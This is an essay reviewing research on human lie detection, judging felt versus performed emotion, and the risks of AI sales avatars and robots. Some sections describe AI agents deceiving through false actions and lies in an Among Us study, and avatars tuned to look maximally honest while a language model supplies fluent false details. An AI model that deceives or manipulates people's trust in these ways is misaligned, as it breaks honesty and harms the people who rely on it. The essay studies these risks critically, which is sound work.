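Despite what people say in surveys, eye contact has little influence on whom they disbelieve. Gaze aversion, a separate measure, has rather more, at 0.28. People seem not to know how they make these judgments, but their judgments are more sensible than their explanations suggest. Across 57 cues, those more closely linked to lying also tended to influence judges more (r = 0.59). In 25 samples where researchers measured both links in the same study, the correlation was 0.72. Judges never got the direction of a cue significantly wrong, but they overrated cues, whose average link was 0.09 with lying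 and 0.25 with judgments.

Real judges use several cues together, so Hartwig and Bond also split overall accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × matching

Accuracy here is the correlation between judgments and the truth, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfection. The predictability of lying is how well a statistical formula can predict from a sender's cues whether she is lying. The predictability of judgments is how well a similar formula can predict whether people will think she is lying. Matching is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high if people weigh the cues in roughly the right proportions. The numbers are:

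0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

If people weighed the cues perfectly, matching would rise from 0.93 to 1, but accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If liars' behaviour were twice as revealing, accuracy would double to 0.42. So people struggle to detect lies mainly because liars' behaviour reveals little. In other kinds of judgment that psychologists have studied this way, the cues correlate with the right answer at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.36 for lie detection.

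The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three figures, which came from different sets of studies. They also had to assume that what one formula misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If judges pick up on something real that researchers failed to measure, matching could be as low as 0.73. Even then, by the same equation with a term added for this, perfect weighing would raise accuracy only to about 0.27, so the conclusion still holds. That conclusion also explains why courses that teach people what to watch for achieve so little.

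### Words against faces

Vrij says in BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* that the most common misconception about deception is "the idea that non-verbal lie detection works." He recommends examining what people say. In a survey of experts, 72% agreed that liars give fewer details than truth-tellers. Luke considers this cue promising, despite his doubts about the literature.

How much better words are than behaviour depends on the comparison. A judge can reach 56% accuracy using details and only 50% using eye contact, but vocal tension, the best vocal cue, gets her to 55%. Formal methods for analysing statements have a larger advantage. In these, an assessor checks the account against a list of criteria, such as whether it is coherent and describes times and places. Bogaard and colleagues cite average success rates of around 70% for such methods. That is 16 points above the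 usual 54%, but this compares a systematic procedure with untrained people's first impressions, so the advantage does not all come from the words. In Hartwig and Bond's 2014 comparison of studies, the accuracy of their statistical predictions did not depend on whether the cues were visible, vocal or verbal.

Ordinary people get almost none of this benefit. In the January 2026 experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, participants who read a transcript did not do significantly better than those who watched the video. Before judging any statements, participants said what they believed about 17 verbal cues, and on average they were right about five or six. They were split almost evenly on whether liars give more or fewer details. About 60% thought that liars correct themselves more often, although earlier research associates spontaneous corrections with honest accounts. People with more accurate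 beliefs gave true statements slightly higher credibility ratings (r = 0.14), but were no better at recognising lies.

In a study that Levine also describes, Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando sent mock passengers with false stories through security at international airports. Agents trained for two weeks to watch for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while agents trained to question passengers about their stories caught about two-thirds. Questioning gave the second group information that silent observers don't get, so the result is mostly evidence for questioning, which a later section discusses. It is also strong evidence against relying on manner alone.

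### Honest-looking people

People form firm impressions of who is honest, even though behaviour reveals little about it. According to Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, they are responding to a sender's demeanour, which varies greatly from person to person. Some people seem honest whatever they say, while others arouse suspicion even when they are telling the truth. He finds that how honest someone seems depends on a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions, and that for most people it has no correlation with how honest they are. Different audiences form similar impressions of the same person, even across cultures.

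Senders differ in how believable they are far more than judges differ in skill. In Bond and DePaulo's 2008 meta-analysis, judges' skill had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point after accounting for chance. The liar's credibility affected the outcome of a judgment more than any other difference between individuals. Data from the two speakers in Levine's training experiment suggest part of the reason. The speakers differed from each other on seven of the eight measured behaviours, by 0.41 to 2.72 standard deviations. When a behaviour differed between the same speaker's lies and truths, the difference was only 0.20 to 0.35 standard deviations.

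Levine and seven colleagues tested the effect of demeanor in *Sender demeanor* (2011). In some conditions they matched demeanor to honesty, using truths from honest-looking people and lies from dishonest-looking people. In others they did the reverse. Suppose, for example, that judges believe honest-looking senders 80% of the time and dishonest-looking senders 40% of the time, whether or not they are lying. With matched senders, judges correctly believe 80% of the truths and doubt 60% of the lies, for an average accuracy of 70%. With mismatched senders, they believe only 40% of the truths and doubt only 20% of the lies, for an average of 30%. If demeanor and honesty are unrelated, the average is 50%. Accuracy can therefore range from 30% to 70% without any change in how perceptive the judges are.

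In the experiments, whether senders' demeanour matched their honesty explained as much as 98% of the variation in accuracy. That figure can't be applied to everyday life, because the researchers deliberately picked senders who looked especially honest or dishonest. But the experiments do show that similar people can look like excellent or terrible lie detectors depending only on whom they are shown.

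Levine argues that average accuracy is 54% rather than 50% because a few people are transparent liars, so bad at lying that nearly everyone can tell. If judges could read 8% of senders perfectly and had to guess about the rest, they would be right 54% of the time. However, *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, which analysed more than 45,000 judgments with several messages from each sender, did not find that some senders were generally easier to read than others, perhaps because even bad liars are sometimes convincing. Individual messages accounted for 21% of the variation in accuracy, and judges for less than 0.01%.

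The same analysis fits more easily with the rest of Levine's account. Someone who always looks honest will be easy to judge when she tells the truth and hard to judge when she lies, so over several statements she will seem about as easy to read as anyone else. But the analysis does suggest that he understates how much the verdict depends on the listener. Differences between judges were the largest source of variation in whether people answered "lie" or "truth", accounting for 12% of it, so how trusting a customer is may matter as much as how honest a salesman looks.

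### An honest manner can be chosen

A company can select or design an honest manner whether or not its statements are true. Employers can already do this to some extent by hiring salespeople whom customers instinctively trust, but avatars give companies much more control. A developer could create 100 versions of a face and voice, have each one read the same script, ask a panel of people how honest each one seems, and release the one rated most honest. If the ratings followed a bell curve and the panel were reliable, that version would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Levine already has a copyrighted index for measuring honest demeanor, which people may use only with his permission.

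The lens model research suggests which traits to try in the 100 versions. People tend to believe speakers who seem competent and cooperative and who have pleasant faces. They also tend to judge baby-faced speakers as liars less often (r = −0.37, across 14 samples). These findings come from human speakers, so a developer would have to check that they hold for artificial ones.

Designers can also give an avatar the better verbal cues to honesty, such as detail. People may offer few details when they lie because inventing them takes effort and gives others something to check. A language model can supply a street name, a dish and the weather for a weekend in Lisbon that never happened, as fluently as it summarises a real hotel bill. A customer who has learned to distrust vague stories could still be deceived, because the system's false stories need not be vague.

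Human salespeople naturally vary in how honest they seem. Some liars look shifty and lose sales, and so do some honest salespeople. A company that uses a single avatar can show every customer the most trusted manner it has found. Research on human deception gives those customers no reason to treat an honest-seeming manner as a sign of honesty.

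## Telling felt emotion from performed emotion, in people and machines

People might notice that a salesman's smile is fake even if they can't tell when he is lying. Rosenberg's complaint about avatars is largely that users see warmth or concern that corresponds to nothing in the system. If people are good at spotting false warmth in one another, a convincing avatar deprives them of that defense, however poorly they detect lies.

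To test whether people can tell felt emotion from performed emotion, researchers ask judges which displays are real. They get spontaneous displays by provoking the emotion, for instance with a funny film or a bucket of iced water, and posed displays by asking someone to produce the expression. The two kinds can overlap. Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021) point out in *Expression Authenticity* that a man who laughs harder because his friends are there has a real feeling and is also controlling how he shows it. In practice, researchers usually call a display "genuine" when something happened that should have caused the feeling.

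### Smiles, laughter, tears and pain

According to a popular theory, a felt smile crinkles the skin around the eyes, while a polite one moves only the mouth. Zloteanu and Krumhuber find no strong support, in the laboratory or in everyday settings, for the leakage theorists' claim that people cannot deliberately move "reliable muscles" like those around the eyes. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* reports that people identify genuine smiles about 55% of the time in some studies and nearly 70% in others. Part of this difference may come from how researchers choose the smiles. If they use only textbook examples of each kind, they are testing whether people can spot the feature used to choose them.

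People are better at telling real laughter from fake than at telling truth from lies. *Laughter and culture* describes an experiment by Bryant and colleagues in which 884 listeners around the world heard 36 laughs, half of them spontaneous, and judged each "real" or "fake". Average accuracy ranged from 56% to 69% across the groups. For a listener with no bias toward either answer, that is a d′ between 0.3 and 1.0, compared with 0.20 for lies. Listeners tended to believe laughs that were higher in pitch and varied more in loudness, both of which go with bodily excitement. Designers could use the same properties to make an artificial laugh more convincing.

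Real tears are harder to tell from acted ones. In *The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image*, van Roeyen, Riem and colleagues (2020) showed 202 people eight silent clips of two to seven seconds, four of people really crying and four of actors. Participants judged 57% of the clips correctly. They accepted 62% of the real tears and 48% of the acted ones as real, which gives a d′ of about 0.37. With only four clips of each kind, one good actor could change that figure a lot.

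Participants' ratings of a crying person's reliability depended far more on whether they believed the tears were real than on whether the tears were real. On a scale up to 100, they gave an average of 55 to people they thought were really crying and 27 to people they thought were faking. The people who were really crying scored 43, and the actors scored 41. An honest person whose crying looks fake is therefore judged nearly as unreliable as an actor who is caught faking.

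People are worst at telling real from performed emotion when the expression is pain. Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Decoding of Facial Movement Reveals Deceptive Pain Expressions*, found that people could not tell real pain from faked pain better than chance, and that training raised their accuracy only to 55%. A computer that measured the facial movements reached 85%. UC San Diego's *Computers spot false faces better than people* explains that faked expressions differed from real ones in how they moved over time, not in the use of any single muscle. In *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, viewers judged 63% of posed pain faces to be real but only 56% to 57% of spontaneous ones. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

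People detect lies poorly mainly because liars' behaviour reveals little. The computer's result suggests that faked pain, by contrast, differs visibly from real pain. Ordinary people watching a face miss the difference, so they detect faked pain about as poorly as they detect lies.

Results also vary with the emotion and with whether the face is moving. *Recognizing Genuine From Posed Facial Expressions* describes a study in which adults and children could both tell real happiness from posed happiness, only adults could do so for sadness, and neither group could for fear. *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions* found that people did better with moving faces than with still ones, and that posed surprise and sadness were more recognisable than the genuine expressions. People who pose an emotion are trying to make it recognisable, which people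 who feel it may not be doing.

### Remorse

Remorse has the highest stakes of these displays, because courts punish defendants who seem to lack it. Susan Bandes, a law professor at DePaul University, calls a failure to show remorse one of the most powerful factors in criminal sentencing, including death sentences. Yet the American Judges Association's *Remorse & Sentencing* (2016) reports that she finds no evidence that anyone can accurately evaluate remorse in a courtroom.

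Felt and performed emotion may look different. Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues filmed 31 Canadian undergraduates describing something they had really done wrong, with either genuine or fabricated remorse, and coded nearly 300,000 frames, according to UBC Okanagan. The fabricated remorse came with a wider range of emotions. *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* notes that micro-expressions appeared in fewer than a fifth of the accounts and did not distinguish genuine remorse from fabricated remorse.

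Judges in court don't have 300,000 coded frames to examine. *Exploring remorse behaviors* also found differences between real and feigned remorse, but says they are probably too small for a judge to notice. When its author surveyed 56 judges, the sign of feigning they named most often was looking away, which has little to do with lying. In another study, which a researcher described to MEL Magazine, half the judges thought a remorseful man would look them in the eye, and half thought he would look at the floor. The judges in the survey also compared what a defendant said with what he had done before the hearing, which is a much better method because it doesn't depend on his face.

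Televised appeals for missing relatives are another real-life test, because some of the people appealing have murdered the relative and are lying while performing grief. Van Roeyen and colleagues report that police officers who watched recordings of such appeals were right 50% of the time, no better than anyone else.

### Trust in a still face

People will also rate how trustworthy a stranger is from a photograph, even when the face shows no emotion. Alberts and Castel (2025), in *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults*, showed 96 young and 96 older adults 36 neutral faces, half of them real photographs and half computer-made. On a trustworthiness scale from 0 to 10, young adults gave the real faces 5.0 and the artificial ones 3.8. Older adults gave them 5.4 and 5.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

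The researchers then labelled some faces at random as belonging to people who had committed a scam. Average trust in those faces fell from 4.8 to 4.1, a small drop for news of fraud, partly because participants remembered only about two-thirds of the labels. The experiment shows that people readily form first impressions of a face, and that later information about the person only partly displaces them. It can't show whether those impressions are ever accurate, because the labels were random.

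Young people's wariness of artificial faces may not last, because the faces in this experiment looked dated and came from software that predates current image generators.

### When a display is worth believing

Two theories explain why a display of emotion might protect the person who sees it. Amotz Zahavi, an Israeli biologist, argued in the 1970s that animals can trust one another's signals when those signals handicap the sender. A sickly peacock could not carry a large tail, so a large tail is evidence of health. The economist Robert Frank applied similar reasoning to feelings. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating makes a good business partner even when cheating would be profitable, but only if others can recognise her conscience. Emotions can therefore work as commitment devices, which bind a person to behave well later, if they are visible and hard to fake.

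What matters is the difference in cost between people who have the feeling and people who don't. Suppose a borrower gains *b* if the lender believes he is sorry. Then tears separate the sorry from the rest only if:

cost to someone who is sorry < *b* < cost to someone who is not

If a lender's forgiveness is worth 10 to a borrower, and the effort of crying, on the same scale, is 2 for a borrower who is sorry and 15 for one who is faking, then only the sorry borrowers will cry. If acting lessons reduce the faker's effort to 6, both kinds will cry, and the lender can't tell from the crying who is sorry.

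Real displays fall somewhere in between, and Bayes' rule gives the amount a lender can learn:

odds that the feeling is real, after seeing the display = odds before × (chance of such a display if the feeling is real ÷ chance of it if the feeling is absent)

In the crying experiment, viewers found 62% of real tears and 48% of acted ones convincing, a ratio of 1.3. A viewer who starts at even odds and finds the tears convincing should end up 57% sure they are real. For the groups of listeners who did best with laughter, the ratio would be about 2.2, and a listener who starts at even odds and finds the laughter convincing would end up 69% sure it is real.

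Frank's theory can hold even if some people fake successfully, because a display that most people find hard to fake is still informative. Blushing may be a good example, since people who want to stop blushing can't. But Zloteanu and Krumhuber conclude that people can produce genuine-looking displays of emotion, and that viewers lean towards believing them. *A Call for the Empirical Investigation of Tear Stimuli* finds that researchers often describe tears as an honest signal without the evidence to justify it. Some actors cry by recalling a real loss, so their tears and even their sadness are genuine but unrelated to the scene.

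An avatar can cry or blush just as easily whatever the company behind it intends, since blushing, for example, only requires changing the colour of some pixels. Its displays therefore carry no information of the kind Zahavi and Frank describe, unless something outside the display, such as a legal penalty, makes false ones expensive.

People discount a signal if they know it was easy to produce. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with 399 participants and found that people took an apology as weaker evidence of the sender's warmth when it was labelled as partly AI-written. The label also made a sender who blamed someone else seem less cold, so it did not simply lower people's opinion of the sender. People ought to discount a spoken apology from a troubled-looking avatar in the same way, but whether they do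 needs its own test.

### Can an artificial face leak?

Leakage requires a hidden state that affects the face in ways the person cannot prevent. An avatar may well have something like a hidden state, such as an instruction to push the more expensive insurance policy, but that instruction need not affect its face.

Designers could give an avatar a tell by accident. In Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella's experiment, a language model given the social situation chose suitable signs of leakage for a character who was hiding her feelings. If the software that picks a sales avatar's gestures has access to its sales instructions, it might make the avatar look shifty for the same reason, which is that people with something to hide behave that way in the training data. Instructions might also subtly alter the avatar's wording or timing. Any such traces would be statistical, though, and a company could look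 for them in thousands of test conversations and remove them. A customer would have more trouble finding them, with only one conversation to go on and no knowledge of how the avatar looks when it has nothing to hide.

Designers could also deliberately link a robot's lying to signs of nervousness. In 2025 Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, in *RoboLeaks*, proposed an experiment with Furhat, a robot with an animated face projected onto its head. The robot would coach a student through the code-breaking game Mastermind and sometimes praise bad guesses. In one version it would give the false praise calmly. In another it would widen its eyes in fear, blink 50% more often, raise its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on some words, and add "uh" and short pauses. In a third it would give only accurate feedback. The researchers expected the nervous version to seem more human than the calm one and to lose less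 of the student's trust. They published the design and predictions without having run the experiment.

The proposal is odd because the cues are supposed to make the lie more transparent without spoiling its effect. If the student notices that the praise is false, it will probably stop encouraging him, and if he doesn't notice, the cues haven't made the lie more transparent to him. Built-in nervousness could be a far more reliable sign of lying than anything people do, but only in robots whose makers choose to install it. This creates a bigger problem outside the classroom, where a dishonest company would leave it out, and customers who had learned to expect it would then trust that company's robot more.

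### Deceiving by what a body does

A body can mislead through its actions as well as its face. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in a three-dimensional version of the party game Among Us. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters, who try to kill the others as they complete small tasks. Players can't talk while moving around, but when someone finds a dead player or calls a meeting, they discuss who is guilty and vote to eject a suspect. An imposter can therefore pretend to do a task at a workstation, then lie about it at the meeting.

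The researchers catalogued 23 kinds of deceptive act and found that the physical ones correlated more strongly with winning than the verbal ones. Across 192 matches, killing only when no witness was near (0.43) and running away afterwards (0.41) correlated most strongly with an imposter victory. Accusing somebody else correlated weakly (0.16), and making up an alibi did not correlate at all. In a further comparison of models, the three most successful imposters pretended to do tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful.

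That last contrast rests on six models, and in the earlier 192 matches, pretending to do tasks had a slightly negative correlation with winning. The game probably also understates the value of lying. The innocent players won by voting out both imposters in only 7 of the 192 matches, so imposters seldom needed to persuade others not to vote against them. With only their own first-person view, imposters made no kills in ten games, so the researchers gave every agent a map showing the other players' last known positions.

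All the victims were AI agents too, so the experiment did not measure how easily such behaviour would fool a person. It does show that an agent can coordinate false words and false actions without a face or feelings. Unlike a fake smile, physical deception of this kind leaves evidence that can expose it, such as a kitchen that is still dirty after a household robot has pretended to clean it.

### Is a robot's smile a deception in itself?

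Some philosophers think that a robot deceives people just by seeming to have feelings. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main positions. Matthias holds that a robot deceives when it suggests a mental or emotional capacity it does not have. The Sharkeys agree that the illusion of a mind is deceptive in itself, and stress that people can end up with false beliefs even if nobody meant to mislead them. Sorell and Draper define deception much more narrowly, holding that a robot's design deceives only people who take it for a real human or animal. By their standard, a widow who enjoys talking to a robot cat and knows it is a robot has not been deceived.

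As Esposito and colleagues summarise, the legal philosopher John Danaher separates three cases. A robot can misrepresent the outside world, display a state that it lacks, or conceal something about itself, such as what its makers programmed it to do. Danaher doubts that the second case is really deception, and considers only the third a betrayal. Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the second and third can't be separated, because people infer hidden states from displayed ones. He seems to be right about sales avatars, since an avatar's warm smile is useful to the company mainly because a customer may take it to mean that the avatar is on her side.

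The public's view is closer to Danaher's. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people each read a short story about one of his three kinds of deception. They judged concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least. Reading about a robot that feigns sadness is very different from seeing one do it, and one of the researchers, Andres Rosero, told AIhub in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) that experiments with real or simulated robots would probably reveal more about how people perceive such behaviour.

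Babel and colleagues, who graded levels of humanlike design in 2026, agree with the Sharkeys that a robot can deceive by seeming to have a mind. Neither group calls every form of deception unethical. A robot vacuum cleaner that announces "I love to vacuum!" is rated at Babel and colleagues' highest level because it claims a feeling. If it adds that it is only a robot and can't love anything, it drops to level 1, where they think most products should be. They would permit the highest level only in extreme cases, such as a robot telling a suicidal person that it will miss them, and only with prior consent.

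Their scheme grades what a machine claims, regardless of what users believe, so a designer can apply it before anyone uses the product. But it can't establish whether anyone is fooled. If deception means deliberately causing a false belief, researchers have to find that out from users, which is difficult. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of robots with people who have dementia, the group in which false beliefs seem most likely, and could not determine which design features caused those beliefs. A woman who strokes a robot cat and tells it about her day may think it is alive, or may just like having something to talk to.

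## Why people presume honesty, and how lies are found out

People are poor at judging honesty from someone's face or manner, yet most get through an ordinary week without falling victim to a liar. One reason is that most of what they hear is true. Another is that when they do discover a lie, they usually discover it by other means, often after the conversation is over. If people are protected from human liars mainly for these two reasons, they lose little protection when they can't read a speaker's face.

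### The presumption of honesty

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine explains that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and that until then they don't consider that they might be hearing a lie. This goes further than truth bias. A juror who weighs up a witness and decides to believe her may be biased towards belief, but she has at least considered whether the witness is lying. A man who asks a stranger the way to the station usually follows her directions without considering whether she is honest.

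Levine's favourite example, described in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), comes from experiments on other topics in which a research assistant pretends to be a participant. Real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is near zero rather than the usual 54%. The example is a little extreme, since few people imagine that a university would plant an actor beside them, but that lack of suspicion is more or less Levine's point. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, likewise reports that people in typical deception experiments seldom judge honesty unless the researcher prompts them. He adds that people obviously do judge honesty in everyday life, so something there must prompt them to.

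The 54% figure comes from people who knew they were taking a lie-detection test. A customer who isn't wondering whether a salesman is honest will presumably catch fewer lies than they did.

Levine uses the term "triggers" for things that can make a listener stop presuming honesty. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, list the main ones: the speaker has a good reason to lie, behaves the way people expect liars to behave, contradicts himself, or says something that conflicts with what the listener knows. Someone else contradicting the speaker is also a trigger. A trigger can come months after the lie. If it is strong enough, the listener starts to examine the statement, and may decide that it was a lie or go back to believing it.

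*How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings and Veracity Judgments* reports an experiment in which participants assessed three statements about sexual harassment. Most participants without background information judged all three to be true. Those who learned of a possible motive to lie were more doubtful of all but the highest-quality statement, which they still tended to believe. Suspicion made people examine the statements more closely, which is reassuring if liars cannot produce statements good enough to satisfy them.

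As a graduate student, Levine helped run an experiment that made some participants suspicious, and found that even they believed more than they doubted. He put this down to flawed or lazy thinking, but he now considers such trustfulness useful. In *When to believe lies*, he asks readers to imagine a world where nobody could presume honesty. People would have to assess every piece of incoming information, and communication would bog down.

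### How often people lie

Presuming honesty is useful only if lies are fairly rare, and for most speakers they seem to be. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 US adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said none. The average was 1.65, which fits the popular claim that people tell one or two lies a day but doesn't describe most people. The median was zero, and one person reported 53. About 5% of respondents told half of all the reported lies, and the top 1% told more than a fifth.

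The survey relied on people to report their own lies. It defined lying in neutral terms to encourage candour, but some people will have forgotten small lies or kept quiet about large ones. Serota and Levine (2014), who also found that a few people tell a large share of the lies in the United Kingdom, cite research in which people's reports of their own lying correlated with other measures of it. Levine's *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* reports the same pattern in seven later studies on five continents.

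Counting lies per day doesn't show what fraction of messages are lies. Among 632 people who reported their lies every day for 91 days, lies made up about 7% of all communication, and nearly nine in ten of those lies were white lies. Someone who believed everything these people said would be right about 93% of the time, and most of her mistakes would be believing white lies.

Because lying is unevenly distributed among people, the presumption of honesty also has a weakness. It suits the average speaker but will fail repeatedly with a prolific liar, and the listener may not know she is dealing with one.

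### The veracity effect and the base rate

In experiments, judges recognise truths more often than lies. Deception researchers call this the veracity effect, and it follows almost automatically from truth bias. Someone who can't tell lies from truths, but believes 56% of everything he hears, will be right about 56% of the truths and 44% of the lies. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis did slightly better, correctly classifying 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

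The familiar 54% is the average of those two numbers, and it applies only when half of the messages are lies. In *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, their 2025 reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, Levine and Serota examine this from the standpoint of truth-default theory, because experimenters use the half-and-half mix almost everywhere. In 2001 Hee Sun Park and Levine had proposed a formula for accuracy under any other mix:

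accuracy = share of truths × truth accuracy + share of lies × lie accuracy

This is the accuracy equation from the first section in different words, since truth accuracy is one minus the false-alarm rate. If a tenth of the messages are lies, it gives:

accuracy = 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% = 54.9% + 4.7% = 59.6%

The table compares judges like Bond and DePaulo's with someone who simply believes everything.

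| Share of messages that are lies | Ordinary judges | Believing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 10% |

Ordinary people's accuracy at telling lies from truths falls by 1.4 points for every extra ten lies in a hundred messages. When lies make up less than about 45% of what they hear, they would be right more often if they believed everything than if they tried to pick out the lies.

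At the lowest of these rates, most accusations are also wrong. If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, the judges doubt 47 of the lies and 351 of the 900 truths, so only about 12% of their accusations are correct.

It might seem that people should therefore never question anyone. But these figures treat every mistake as equally bad, and some lies cost far more than a moment's unjust suspicion. With one lie in ten messages, judging by manner prevents 47 deceptions for every 351 honest people it offends, so it is worth doing if being taken in costs more than about 7.5 times as much as doubting an honest speaker. By that reckoning a man should believe his neighbour's account of her holiday, but not a caller who wants his savings moved by noon. (He should do something better than study the caller's tone of voice, too.)

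Being more suspicious in general doesn't help. Levine summarises the experiments as showing that suspicion makes people more accurate about lies and less accurate about truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. Suppose a warning raises the share of lies that judges recognise from 47% to 57%, and lowers the share of truths they recognise from 61% to 51%. If half of the messages are lies, judges are still right 54% of the time. If a tenth are lies, their accuracy drops from 59.6% to 51.6%.

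*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* reports two experiments in which distrustful participants judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars, by as much as two standard deviations. The researchers attributed this to false beliefs about cues to lying. Levine rejects the finding because cues such as gaze and posture have almost no connection with lying in either direction, so relying on them should leave a judge near chance. To do much worse than chance, a judge would need to use a cue that strongly indicated the opposite of what she thought, or be judging very untypical liars. His objection seems right, given how closely hundreds of other results cluster around 54% accuracy.

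### A rival explanation: people use context because cues are poor

The Park–Levine formula assumes that judges believe people at the same rate however many liars they meet. The psychologist Chris Street thinks people are more flexible than this, and he sets out his theory, the Adaptive Lie Detector account, in *ALIED* (Street, 2015).

Street distinguishes two kinds of information. Individuating information concerns the statement itself, such as a confession that it is false, or the number of details in it. Context-general information concerns statements of that sort, for example that the speaker rarely lies, or that salespeople often do. Street argues that people prefer individuating information, but it is usually weak, so they supplement it with what they know about the context. On this account, truth bias is an informed guess that the speaker is honest, based on the fact that most people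 in most contexts are. In a context where most people lie, the same process should produce a bias towards disbelief.

Bayes' rule, which the last section applied to tears and laughter, shows why such a strategy makes sense. Suppose that one statement in ten is a lie, so the odds of a lie are 1 to 9, and a judge decides from a man's manner that he is lying. Bond and DePaulo's judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, a ratio of 1.2. Her verdict therefore raises the odds only to 1.2 to 9, the same 12% found earlier, and the estimate still depends almost entirely on the context. Now suppose instead that she finds a hotel bill placing him in another city, and that such a bill is 50 times as likely to turn up if he is lying. The odds become 50 to 9, or 85%, an estimate that depends mostly on the bill rather than the context.

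Several findings support Street's view. Truth bias shrinks when experimenters let judges answer "unsure", which suggests that some of it is guesswork. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to disbelieve them. People who have reason to expect falsehood can disbelieve as quickly and easily as others believe. If people believed by default, disbelief should take more time or effort.

People also lean towards disbelief when judging news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants doubted true stories more than they believed false ones, the reverse of the veracity effect, but they told the two apart fairly well (d = 1.12). Judging a headline differs from judging a stranger's story about her weekend, though, because readers can compare the headline with what they know of the world and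 are not face to face with its source.

Street and Levine's most useful disagreement is about what happens when people expect lies. Street predicts that, at least where cues are weak, these people will become more accurate as lies become more common. He takes Levine's truth-default theory to predict that accuracy will keep falling as lies become more common, whatever people expect. If, for example, judges who expect lies leaned towards disbelief as strongly as judges normally lean towards belief, they would recognise 61% of lies and 47% of truths. Their accuracy would then rise from 48.4% when a tenth of the messages are lies to 59.6% when nine tenths are, as Street predicts.

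A supporter of Levine could, however, treat the expectation of lies as a trigger that ends the default presumption of honesty. Street reasonably complains that the list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that makes people doubt a statement can count as one. But Levine has committed himself to something testable, since he says he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data, even among suspicious participants. Street concedes that making people suspicious sometimes weakens truth bias without reversing it. An experiment that used the same recordings throughout, but varied both the expectation of lies and their actual frequency, would test both accounts.

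To test whether people believe others by default, without considering deceit, a researcher would have to avoid asking about honesty, because the question would make them consider it. She could instead interrupt people as they listened and ask what they were thinking. If they rarely mentioned deceit, even where lies were common, that would favour Levine. Street's best evidence comes from people who had to judge whether someone was lying, while Levine's comes from people who never thought to, so each may be largely right about his own case. Levine and Street compared their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* (2024) and agree that the two make many of the same predictions about behaviour. Under either theory, the result for a customer is much the same. When she has little information, she believes a speaker she meets in a setting she associates with honesty.

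### How people discover lies in everyday life

In 2002 Park, Levine and three colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. Only about 2% had relied solely on the liar's words or behaviour at the time, and about 11% had combined these with other information. The rest mostly said they learned of the lie from other people, physical evidence, a conflict with something they already knew, or a confession. They often found out hours, weeks or months later. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, whose stories are presumably easier to check than a stranger's.

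Other researchers repeated the survey and got similar results. Sánchez and colleagues report that, across the four studies available in 2019, 82% of the clues people mentioned had nothing to do with behaviour and 17% were behavioural.

Memory may distort such answers, so Sánchez and her colleagues asked students to fill in a form whenever they caught somebody lying to them face to face. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies. They discovered 41 of these without having suspected anything beforehand. A student might learn from a photograph, for example, that a friend who was supposedly at home studying had gone to a party. Of the clues that exposed these 41 lies, 83% were non-behavioural, most often a piece of evidence.

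The students had suspected the other 26 lies before discovering them, and in these cases they did pay attention to the liar. About a third of their methods for checking a suspicion involved behaviour. But the method they named as most useful for a particular lie involved behaviour in 4 cases and other information in 14. They caught 43% of all the lies within ten minutes, so discovery is not always as slow as the 2002 survey suggests.

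The diary also suggests that people discover only a small proportion of the lies they are told. Each student caught fewer than three lies in 70 days. If people around them lied as often as the American adults in the 2010 survey said they did, each student would have been told more than 100. The comparison is very rough, because it mixes two countries and includes lies told in writing or by phone, and the students may not have reported trivial lies. But even if the true proportion caught were several times higher, it would still be small.

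These surveys all share a bias because people can only describe the lies they discovered. A wife who correctly suspects from her husband's face that he is lying, but never confirms it, may not count that as a discovery. She may also be confident and wrong. According to the National Communication Association, a realistic study of lie detection requires researchers to know the truth, but here they have only the participant's word. The surveys therefore show which methods people credit with success, not how often each method succeeds.

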